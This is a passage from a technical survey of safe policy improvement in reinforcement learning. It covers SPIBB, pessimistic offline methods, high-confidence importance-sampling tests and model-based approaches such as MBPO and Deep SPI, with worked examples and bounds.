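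The two methods can weight the same state differently. The first gives a high weight to a state that the next policy will often visit, but DisCor lowers that state's weight if the critic's targets there are unreliable. Both approaches are reasonable, since the critic needs to be accurate in the states the agent will visit, but training on wrong targets won't make it accurate. Neither method can help with an action that is missing from the buffer. Chen and colleagues also limit their claims to fairly small shifts while the agent is still collecting data.

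### Matching the current policy more closely

A method can change how an agent collects data without looking ahead to the next policy. Corrado and Hanna (2026), in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling*, aim to make the data match the *current* policy more closely than simply sampling actions from that policy would. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and after nine visits to a state the agent has taken the first action four times and the second five times. Choosing at random might widen the imbalance, so the agent takes the first action. Their algorithm, PROPS, does this approximately for continuous actions by making under-represented actions more likely.

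Across six simulated robot tasks with 50 runs each, PROPS matched PPO's final scores with about 60% of the data. In a small grid world where chance imbalances could steer the agent to the worse of two goals, the success rate rose from about 77% to 100%.

But PROPS reduces random error in the sample, not the shift from one policy to the next. In the two-decision example, a thousand episodes that match the old policy perfectly contain one instance of $b$. This removes the 37% chance that $b$ never appears, but the next policy would play $b$ in every episode. Corrado and Hanna note that the same technique could make the data match any chosen policy. An agent could therefore use it to collect data that match a provisional next policy, though it would still have to decide when that policy was good enough to adopt.

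## Improving a policy from a fixed dataset

An agent cannot sample ahead if it cannot act until its new policy goes into use. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a decision may take years to appear, and of software on many separate devices that nobody can patch quickly. A bad update can then do harm for a long time before anyone corrects it. Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, deals with such cases, in which the agent has to use a fixed set of records to choose its next policy.

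### What the guarantee says

A known policy, the baseline $\pi_b$, has collected the data. The user chooses an allowed loss $\zeta$ and a failure probability $\delta$. An algorithm achieves safe policy improvement if the policy $\pi'$ that it returns satisfies

$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi'}(s_0) \ge V^{\pi_b}(s_0) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the datasets the baseline might have produced. At $\delta = 0.05$, up to one dataset in twenty may lead to a policy that loses more than $\zeta$. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, in which the dataset is fixed and the environment is uncertain. An algorithm that always returns the baseline meets the definition, so a useful method must also improve the policy reasonably often.

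The simplest approach is to build an estimated model, in which the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the data, and find the best policy for that model. Petrik and co-authors showed in 2016 that this is safe if every pair of a state and an action appears in the data at least

$$\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

times. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The condition covers every pair, including actions that the baseline almost never takes, so real datasets rarely meet it.

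### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues relax this condition with an algorithm called SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. It has three steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears, and label a pair "rare" if the count is below a threshold $N$.
2. Build the estimated model.
3. Run policy iteration in that model, but give every rare action the same probability as the baseline does. In each state, the rest of the probability goes to the best-looking action that is not rare.

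An example from their appendix shows one improvement step in a state with four actions.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Rare? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | No | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but there is too little data to justify taking it more often. Action 1 keeps its probability even though it looks worst. A variant of the algorithm can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so here it would drop action 1 and give action 3 a probability of 0.8. The variant has no proof of safety, but in experiments it was usually safer than the original algorithm, probably because actions that a decent baseline seldom takes tend to be bad.

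Suppose we have recorded 10,000 episodes of the old policy in the two-decision example. On average, these contain "left" 9,900 times, "right" 100 times, $a$ 90 times and $b$ 10 times.

| Threshold $N$ | Rare pairs | New policy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Right, $a$ | 0.60 |
| 50 | $b$ | Right, then $a$ 90% of the time | 0.54 |
| 200 | Right, $a$, $b$ | Old policy | 0.5004 |

A low threshold does best here because $b$ always gives a reward of 0, so ten tries are enough to judge it. If $b$ instead gave a reward of 1 half the time, ten tries would include seven or more successes about 17% of the time, and $b$ would look better than $a$. With $N = 50$, such a lucky run could not make the agent play $b$ more often.

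The new policy with $N = 50$ visits $s_1$ a hundred times as often as the old one did, although the data from $s_1$ are thin. The proof that this is safe treats a well-sampled action, together with any rare actions the baseline takes after it, as one long action. The baseline's own runs are samples of that long action. For example, the 100 episodes in which the agent went right show what happens when it goes right and then plays $b$ as often as the baseline does, even though only ten of them contain $b$. The proof therefore requires the baseline to have collected the data.

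With probability at least $1-\delta$, SPIBB is safe with an allowed loss of

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat\Delta,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the gain over the baseline in the estimated model. The threshold $N$ is now a setting of the algorithm and not a demand on the whole dataset.

#### How much data the bound needs

The factor $2^{|S|}$ makes the required $N$ grow in proportion to the number of states. It arises because an action might lead to any state, so the proof has to bound the error for every possible set of next states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by breaking each transition into yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the agent landed in the first state and, if not, whether it landed in the second. Each question has only two answers, so its probabilities are easier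 to estimate. The required $N$ then grows with the logarithm of the number of states. These questions appear only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same. A tighter estimate of the uncertainty in each answer, based on the beta distribution, lowers the required $N$ further.

The table applies their formulas to a task with 100 states, four actions, returns of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$. The calculation assumes no gain in the model.

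| Bound | Required samples of each pair |
|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 100 million |
| Yes-or-no questions | 21 million |
| Yes-or-no questions and beta distribution | 16 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers are infeasible. In practice, researchers set $N$ by hand, often between 5 and 20. In a task with 25 states and four actions, even $N = 200$ and the best of these bounds give a $\zeta$ of about 25 times the largest possible return, before subtracting $\hat\Delta$. Every policy satisfies a guarantee that loose, so the evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds comes from experiments.

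The experiments are fairly convincing for small tasks. Laroche and colleagues used a grid of 25 squares where the baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They repeated the procedure on 100,000 random datasets and averaged the returns of the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Policies learned from the estimated model without restrictions beat the baseline on average, but the worst ones fell far below it, even with large datasets, because some state-action pairs still appeared only once or twice. SPIBB's worst policies stayed at or above the baseline, except for a slight shortfall when both $N$ and the dataset were very small.

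On randomly generated tasks with 50 states, the benefit of SPIBB depended on how good the baseline policy was. With a poor baseline, unrestricted learning was safe and did better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

A deep-learning version replaces exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. No theorem covers this version, but it was tested on a simulated helicopter. Ordinary deep Q-learning produced a policy worse than the baseline. The restricted version raised the average return at every threshold of 1 or more, and the average of the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

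#### Pooling data across states

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the data needed when the user knows that some probabilities are equal. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. The algorithm pools the samples from all state-action pairs that share a probability, so a pair counts as rare only if the whole pool is small. On a grid task and a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, pooling achieved the same performance with less than a hundredth of the data.

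They also remove some actions before looking at the data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently, no optimal policy takes it. Finding such actions requires knowing the rewards and which next states are possible, but not their probabilities. Removing these actions improved data efficiency about a hundredfold on two of the five tasks. A more exact search for useless actions was impractical, since one solver took six hours to decide about a single state-action pair and another stopped after twelve without an answer.

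With pooling, an unlucky estimate affects many pairs at once, and on three tasks the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with standard SPIBB. Raising $N$ from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem on rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses were within the allowed $\zeta$, but this is not very reassuring, because $\zeta$ was about 2,895 on one task, a simulated taxi.

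#### Other versions

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so the policy can move further from the baseline when the data are better. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed that the 2019 paper's claim of provable safety does not hold. They repaired the proof for modified versions of the method, but found that the bounds are useful only with huge amounts of data. A heuristic version performed best in their experiments.

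SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which old records may not include. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds that hold when the algorithm estimates these probabilities from the data.

A policy with a good average return can still cause harm. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield, which limits the agent to actions that are provably safe in a model. The shield, built from the dataset and a list of unsafe states, makes the resulting policy safe with high probability. It also improved average and worst-case returns, especially when data were scarce.

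### Lowering value estimates where data are scarce

Pessimistic methods let the agent choose any action but subtract a penalty from its estimated value if the data on it are thin. Suppose that, with probability $1-\delta$, the estimated model's prediction for each pair (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) is off by at most $u(s,a)$. Subtract $u(s,a)$ from every reward in the model, and let $V_{\text{low}}^{\pi}$ be the value of a policy $\pi$ in this gloomier model. The cancellation behind the performance difference lemma then gives, for every policy,

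$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[u(s,a)\big] \;\le\; V_{\text{low}}^{\pi}(s_0) \;\le\; V^{\pi}(s_0).$$

The agent picks the policy $\pi'$ with the highest $V_{\text{low}}$. For any other policy $\pi$, it follows that

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) \;\ge\; V_{\text{low}}^{\pi'}(s_0) \;\ge\; V_{\text{low}}^{\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(s_0) - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[u(s,a)\big].$$

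The bound no longer depends on which states the new policy $\pi'$ visits. The error is now averaged over the states visited by the comparison policy $\pi$, which can be any policy. If $\pi'$ visits states that the data barely cover, the penalties have already lowered its score, and its score was still the highest. When the comparison policy is the baseline, the bound guarantees safe improvement, and the penalties are small on average because the baseline's data are densest in the states it visits most.

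#### Coverage

The same bound shows what data the agent needs to get close to an optimal policy. Errors in estimated averages usually shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so let $u(s,a) = c/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears among $n$ samples and $c$ is a constant. Let $C$ be the concentrability coefficient, here the largest ratio of the comparison policy's visits to the data's share of any pair. Then the loss relative to that policy is at most about

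$$\frac{2c}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,|S||A|}{n}}.$$

$C$ is 1 for the baseline if the data follow the baseline's visitation distribution, but it may be very large or infinite for an optimal policy. A pessimistic agent therefore needs data that cover only one good policy, while an agent without penalties needs data on every policy it might mistake for a good one.

Coverage in principle may still not be enough for a small dataset. In the two-decision example, take 10,000 episodes and a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$.

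| Pair | Times in the data | Penalty | Value after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, left | 9,900 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| $s_0$, right | 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| $s_1$, $a$ | 90 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| $s_1$, $b$ | 10 | 0.32 | −0.32 |

The value of going right includes the penalties for both steps, so the agent goes left every time and earns 0.50, slightly less than the old policy. It would need about 38,000 episodes before it went right, played $a$ and earned 0.60. SPIBB with $N = 50$ earns 0.54 from the 10,000 episodes.

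Laroche and colleagues saw an extreme form of this caution on their grid. One method chose the policy with the best worst-case return over all models consistent with the data. That policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Another method subtracted a penalty for rarely tried actions, and its results were very sensitive to the penalty's size. A setting of 0.003 gave excellent average returns, but 0.004 made the agent too cautious and 0.002 gave results like those of unrestricted learning. Even the best setting produced some disastrous policies on small datasets.

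An agent could instead maximise the worst-case *improvement* over the baseline, with both policies evaluated in the same model. Uncertainty that affects both policies equally would then cancel. Petrik and co-authors proved that this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm probably does not exist.

#### Penalties for neural networks

In large tasks, almost every state is new, so counts are useless. A common substitute is the disagreement between critics that start from different random weights. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) train two critics and estimate value as their average minus $\beta$ times half the gap between them. They set $\beta = 1$ in all their tests, so the estimate is the smaller of the critics' two values. At each update, their method shifts the policy's action slightly to raise this estimate,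 and uses the shifted action in the critics' targets. They report that this improved two existing offline methods on standard benchmarks.

Their theory covers whether the updates converge, but not whether the final policy beats the one that collected the data. Disagreement between critics is also an imperfect guide to error, because two critics trained on the same data can agree on a wrong value, which makes the penalty zero.

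### Evaluating only the policy that collected the data

Most offline methods run many rounds of approximate policy iteration, and each evaluation needs value estimates for actions that the data may not contain. In 2021, Brandfonbrener and co-authors proposed running only one round. Their critic estimates $Q^{\pi_b}$, the values of the data-collecting policy, so its training targets use only actions in the data. The algorithm then improves the policy once, keeping it close to the data. This method beat the published results of repeated methods on a large part of a standard benchmark.

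Staying close to the data is essential to the method, since the forked Atari agents collapsed when they acted greedily on value estimates for a single fixed policy.

A single round of improvement can also miss a good plan. Suppose the old policy in the two-decision example played $b$ 90% of the time in $s_1$. Going right would then be worth only 0.06 under that policy. One round of improvement would switch to $a$ in $s_1$ but keep going left in $s_0$, for a return of 0.50. Going right would now be worth 0.60, but the policy would not switch to it until a second round.

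In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) study a different kind of step, from one policy to the next in a chain. They start from TD3+BC, an offline method whose policy maximises the critic's value minus a penalty for straying from the actions in the data. Instead of training one policy with a weak penalty, they train several with stronger penalties, each staying close to the one before it, and use the last. They compare the two approaches on nine simulated walking tasks, where a larger "budget" means more freedom to move away from the data.

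| Budget | TD3+BC, mean score | Chain of four, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

Much of the benefit seems to come from training the critic better. The first policy in the chain supplies the actions for the critic's targets, and it stays close to the data because it has only a quarter of the budget. In the middle range, the last policy scored about 9 points above the first, so the first must have scored about 71, which accounts for about 29 of the 38 points gained over TD3+BC. In a control experiment, the later policies all stayed close to the first one instead of to their predecessors, and they did about as well on average.

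Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement that allows for critic error. But the bound averages over the states in the data rather than the states the new policy visits, so it does not guarantee that the return rises.

### When coverage and a good approximator are not enough

Ordinary supervised learning requires only that the training data resemble the test data and that the approximator can represent the right answer. Offline reinforcement learning can fail even when both conditions hold. Foster and co-authors proved in 2021 that there are tasks where the data cover every policy well and the set of possible critics contains the true values, but any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with the number of states, so it would never have enough data if the states were astronomically many.

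Wang, Foster and Kakade had already proved in 2020 that estimating the value of a single given policy can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when a linear formula can represent the values of every policy and the data cover all the inputs to that formula. In their hard cases, the only evidence in the data is a difference in average reward that shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer, while the resulting difference in the policy's value does not shrink.

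These failures can occur because the data contain single steps rather than values, so the critic usually has to bootstrap. A further condition, called Bellman completeness, removes this difficulty. It requires that the approximator can represent the targets computed from the next-state estimates of any critic it can represent. Each round of fitting is then an ordinary regression problem with a representable answer. But completeness is hard to check, and making the approximator more flexible can break it, because every added critic creates new targets that the approximator must also represent.

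### Testing a candidate before using it

A user who wants to know whether one particular policy beats the baseline does not need an accurate critic, only an accurate estimate of one number, the policy's return. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, base their method on this idea:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
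2. Use the training set, by any method, to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability $1-\delta$.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the baseline's return. Otherwise, keep the baseline.

The algorithm must not use the test set to choose the candidate. If it tested two candidates on the same data and accepted either one that passed, the chance of a mistake could reach $2\delta$, and a search over thousands of policies would make the test almost meaningless.

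How can old episodes show the return of a policy that has never run? The estimate multiplies each episode's return $R$ by the importance ratios of all its actions:

$$R\,\prod_{t}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

An episode's probability is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which do not. Dividing its probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that collected the data cancels the transition probabilities and leaves a product of action-probability ratios. Weighting episodes by this product therefore corrects for the change in visited states as well as the change in actions, without a model or a critic. A test that uses these weights is valid even if the candidate policy came from a very inaccurate critic.

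In the two-decision example, the best policy goes right and plays $a$, which the old policy does in 0.9% of episodes. Each of these episodes gets a weight of 111, and all others get zero. About 72 of the 8,000 test episodes have nonzero weight, which gives an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.07. With a normal approximation, the 95% lower bound is 0.48. This is below the old policy's return of 0.5004, so the best policy fails the test. It would typically pass with about 13,500 episodes in total. The candidate that goes right and plays $b$ fails no matter how rare $b$ is in the data, because its estimated return is zero.

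#### Long episodes

The weights become far more variable as episodes get longer. Suppose the old policy picks between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.64 per step, so the effective sample size shrinks by the same factor.

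| Steps per episode | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 840 |
| 10 | 141 | 71 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.5 |

Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that the data needed by tests of this kind grows exponentially with the horizon. The growth is slower for a candidate close to the baseline, because its ratios are near 1. When data are scarce, Thomas and colleagues therefore search only among mixtures of the baseline with another policy, and choose the mixing weight by cross-validation. Conservative policy iteration uses the same kind of mixture, but here the data determine the weight. To justify a single change to the policy in their grid task, conservative policy iteration would have needed more episodes than their whole experiment used.

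#### Choosing the lower bound

Thomas and colleagues compare three lower bounds. One is an inequality that holds for any distribution of weighted returns, and it tends to be very conservative. The others are Student's t-test, which assumes the average is roughly normally distributed, and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. These two need less data, but their error rates can exceed $\delta$ because their assumptions are only approximately true.

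On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the strict inequality needed 900 episodes to produce an improvement, or 400 with the mixtures. Bootstrap methods could certify improvements with as few as 50 episodes. At $\delta = 0.05$, the methods accepted a worse policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on this task, and never on the other two.

Repeating the test weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one mistake over $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$, but Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds. The version that the 2015 paper recommends for repeated use also keeps old test data, even though those data influenced later candidates. With the strict inequality, its guarantee is therefore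 exact only until the first change of policy.

### Weighting visits instead of whole episodes

The return can also be written as an average over individual visits:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_b}}\big[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big], \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi'}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}.$$

Each reward now needs only one weight, the visitation ratio $w$, instead of a product of ratios over all earlier steps. Liu and co-authors introduced an estimator of this kind in 2018. Its estimates can vary far less when different sequences of actions lead to the same states. In the example with ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, suppose the actions don't affect the next state. Both policies then visit the same states, so $w$ is 1.8 or 0.2 at every step, and its average square stays at 1.64 however long the episode lasts.

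But the agent does not know $w$ and has to learn it. For any function $f$ of states and actions, the correct ratio satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',a')\big)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_0,a_0)\big],$$

where $(s,a)$ and the next state $s'$ come from the data, and $\pi'$ chooses $a'$ and $a_0$. The equation expresses a balance. Apart from the starting state, the new policy can visit a state only by arriving from another one. An estimator searches for weights that satisfy this equation for many functions $f$ at once.

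If the learned weights satisfy the equation for $f = Q^{\pi'}$, the estimated return is exact, because the average of $Q^{\pi'}(s,a) - \gamma Q^{\pi'}(s',a')$ is the reward. So the weights don't have to be perfect, but the functions used to check them should be able to represent the new policy's values. This requirement brings back part of the approximation problem that the episode-level test avoided. A confidence bound that accounts only for sampling error is no longer enough, because the weights may be wrong. The approach also doesn't help in the two-decision example, where the visitation ratios for the best policy are 100 and 111.

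### Falling back on the baseline case by case

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines a restriction like SPIBB's with a final test, for single yes-or-no decisions such as whether to treat a patient. The algorithm uses half of its training data to find the policy with the best estimated outcome and a set of others that do almost as well. For each policy in that set, it creates a version that abstains whenever the policy disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half of the data to estimate each version's outcome, adds a small bonus for each abstention, and chooses the version with the highest total.

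The baseline decides wherever the chosen policy abstains. The combined policy then has to beat the baseline on separate test data. The algorithm tries several bonus sizes, makes each test stricter to allow for the repeated attempts, and returns the first policy that passes. The test measures the difference between the two policies' outcomes, and cases where they make the same decision add nothing to it. Abstaining therefore reduces the noise in the test, but it also limits how much the combined policy can improve on the baseline.

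Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the 2015 test on synthetic data. With 1,000 or more cases, their method found improvements most often, gained the most, and kept its error rate at or below 5%. With 500 or fewer cases, a simpler method that tested the best-looking policy without abstaining did better.

The comparison leaves out the main difficulty of reinforcement learning. A decision about one patient does not affect which patient comes next, so the old and new policies face the same mix of cases. Sawarni and colleagues also assume that, for every type of case, each of the two decisions had at least a fixed minimum probability of being made when the data were collected. The importance ratios therefore have a fixed upper limit, and they are not multiplied together over time.

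### Evidence from practical use

These methods seem well suited to medicine, advertising and recommendation, but their published results come mostly from simulations. In their most realistic test, a study of targeted advertising, Thomas and colleagues used real data from a Fortune 20 company. However, they measured the resulting policies in simulation and do not report using them on live customers. Laroche, Wienhöft, Engelen and their colleagues also evaluated their algorithms on simulated tasks.

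*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the bootstrap test to automated driving. The agent replaces its current policy when the lower confidence bound on a candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, then repeats the process with a new candidate. The test doesn't account for uncertainty in the current policy's estimate. If that estimate is too low, a worse candidate can pass, and each round adds another chance of error.

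All these guarantees also assume that the environment stays as it was when the baseline collected the data. If it changes, more data from the same source cannot solve the problem. Thomas and colleagues note that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because conditions change. A test on last year's records can correctly show that a policy would have done better then, but the policy may still do worse now.

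## Learned models of the environment and of reward

Besides a critic, an agent can learn a model of the environment from old behaviour and train a policy inside it. It can also learn a model of the reward and optimise a policy against that, when nobody can write down a formula for what they want. In both cases, the optimised policy may visit states that the old data barely cover, and the learned model has to be accurate there.

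### Planning inside a learned simulator

An environment model predicts the reward and the next state from the current state and action. The agent feeds each predicted state back into the model to simulate a whole run. If each prediction has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 40% of simulated runs contain a mistake within 50 steps. After a mistake, the simulation continues from a state that may be missing from the model's data, or that could never occur.

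Optimisation makes this worse because it tends to select policies whose return the model overestimates. In the two-decision example, a planner using a model that predicts a reward of 1 for $b$ makes the same mistake as the greedy policy did with the faulty critic, and gets a return of 0 instead of the predicted 1. *WoVR* (2026) describes the same problem in robot policies trained inside video models, where prediction errors accumulate and the policy exploits them.

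Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the dependence into a bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error on its training distribution $\mu$, measured as the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. Let $c(\pi)$ be the largest ratio of $\pi$'s visits to $\mu$ for any state and action. With known rewards between 0 and 1, the model's best policy $\pi'$ satisfies

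$$V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi'}(s_0)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{c(\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\;\varepsilon$$

for every comparison policy $\pi$. The term $c(\pi)$ is unavoidable, since no method can match a policy whose states it never sees. But $c(\pi')$ depends on a policy that the agent finds only after fitting the model, and it can be infinite.

Their solution extends DAgger, the imitation-learning method, to environment models:

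1. Find the best policy for the current model.
2. Collect half of the new data by running that policy, and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's runs.
3. Add the new data to all the earlier data, refit the model and repeat.

Each policy's own visits make up half of its round's data, so the model's error on those visits is at most twice its average error for the round. This removes $c(\pi')$ from the bound. The agent can keep all its old data because, unlike an action's value, the environment's response to an action does not depend on the policy. As with DAgger, individual updates can still lower the return.

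Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter, repeating each experiment 20 times. It learned to hover and to fly a circling manoeuvre with all three exploration distributions they tried. Fitting the model to exploration data alone gave good hovering with only one of the three. An older method that used expert data only in the first round stopped improving early, which they attribute to a lack of exploration data.

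Recent robot-learning systems use similar loops. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains a robot policy inside a video model, runs the updated policy on the actual task, and refits the model with the resulting successes and near-successes. *VLAW* (2026) attributes over-optimistic models to training data dominated by successful demonstrations. It therefore trains the model on the policy's real successes and failures along with the original dataset. A model trained only on successes and near-successes may still be too optimistic about actions that fail completely.

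### Short runs in the model

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived an improvement bound that separates model error from policy change. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's average error on the old policy's visits and $\varepsilon_\pi$ the largest change in the policy in any state, both in total variation. For rewards up to 1, the real return is at least the return in the model minus

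$$\frac{2\gamma(\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

Even if the model has no error on the states the old policy visited, a policy change of 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$ makes this penalty 400, while no return exceeds 100.

To limit the accumulation of errors, they start simulated runs from real states in the data and stop after $k$ steps. Taken literally, the penalty in their bound for these short runs is smallest at $k=0$, which means not using the model at all. Apart from a common factor, the first simulated step removes $\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ from the penalty and adds at least $2\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. Later steps remove even less.

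The bound is this pessimistic because it assumes that model error grows as fast as possible when the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured the growth by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later policies. The error rose as the policies moved further from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They then rewrote the bound using $\varepsilon_{m'}$, the model's error on the states the new policy visits. Under the new bound, the first simulated step is worthwhile if $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_\pi$. If $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is half of $\varepsilon_\pi$, the best rollout length at $\gamma=0.99$ is 69 steps.

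MBPO, a practical model-based algorithm, learned faster than earlier methods that use a model and matched the final performance of the best methods that don't. But the argument for using the model depends on how accurate it is on the states the new policy visits, and the agent has to estimate that accuracy by extrapolating from earlier policies.

### Deep SPI

*Deep SPI* limits how much the policy changes instead of limiting the length of the simulated run. It covers agents that also learn a representation, meaning they learn to compress each observation, such as a screen of pixels, into a short internal code. The policy receives only this code, which creates another way for the agent to fail.

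Suppose the agent reaches state $s_2$ with probability 0.9 and $s_3$ with probability 0.1. A risky action earns 2 in $s_2$ but −20 in $s_3$, and a cautious action works equally well in both. If the old policy takes the risky action once in a thousand visits, the two states differ in value by only 0.022, so giving them the same code seems reasonable. The agent may then find that the risky action sometimes earns 2 and start taking it whenever it sees that code. Its average reward becomes $0.9\times2-0.1\times20=-0.2$. *Deep SPI* calls this a confounded update, because a representation that suited the old policy is wrong for the new one. It also describes "out-of-trajectory" errors, in which the model is wrong about a region the old policy rarely visits. In its example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where every real reward is negative, so the policy that is best in the model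 heads for that region.

The proposed safeguard keeps every action's importance ratio between $2-C$ and $C$ in every state, for a constant $C$ between 1 and 2. Repeated updates within this limit never lower the return and converge to the optimum if the advantages are exact, the number of states is finite, and the policy can set its action probabilities independently in each state. Exact policy iteration doesn't need this limit, but the limit becomes important when the agent relies on a model.

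The improvement theorem guarantees that the real gain is at least the gain in the model minus

$$\zeta = T\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

$L_R$ is the average error in predicted rewards, and $L_P$ is the average distance between the predicted and actual next codes. Both averages are over the old policy's visits. $T$ is the average episode length, $D$ is the largest importance ratio, and $K$ limits how much the model's values can differ between nearby codes. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

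- $D$ is below $1/\gamma$, and $\gamma$ is above 0.5.
- The task consists of episodes that eventually end.
- Nearby codes lead to similar rewards and next codes in the model.
- The representation stays fixed during the policy update.

$D$ must stay below $1/\gamma$ because a sequence of actions can become more likely by a factor of $D$ at every step, while discounting shrinks its weight by a factor of $\gamma$. The discounted total stays finite only if $\gamma D$ is below 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, $D$ must stay below about 1.01, so an action's probability can rise from 50% to at most 50.5%. In total variation, this allows a change of 0.005 per state, the same figure as in the bound for constrained policy optimization.

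The margin $\zeta$ is also large. It is about 30 for 100-step episodes with $D=1.005$, an average reward error of 0.001 and perfect predictions of the next code. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, a version of the theorem for sampled data and a discrete representation would require about $5\times10^{14}$ steps of experience to estimate $\zeta$ to within 1 with 95% confidence.

#### The algorithm and its results

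DeepSPI is a version of PPO that subtracts the model's prediction errors from each advantage before clipping. DeepMDP, an earlier method, adds the same errors as a separate training objective. Minimizing that separate objective can change the representation, and with it the policy, by more than the ratio limit allows. DeepSPI discourages such changes, but PPO's clipping cannot rule them out.

One test used a maze with two corridors that look alike to an agent with a poor representation. At the end of the upper corridor, moving up earns a bonus of about 5. At the end of the lower one, which the agent enters 20% of the time, the same move incurs a penalty of about 47. PPO represented both ends identically, always moved right and earned 4.8. DeepSPI distinguished them and earned about 8, close to the 8.01 of the intended policy. However, DeepSPI also used the narrow clipping range that the theory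 requires, while PPO used its default, so the test does not separate the effect of the range from that of the model errors.

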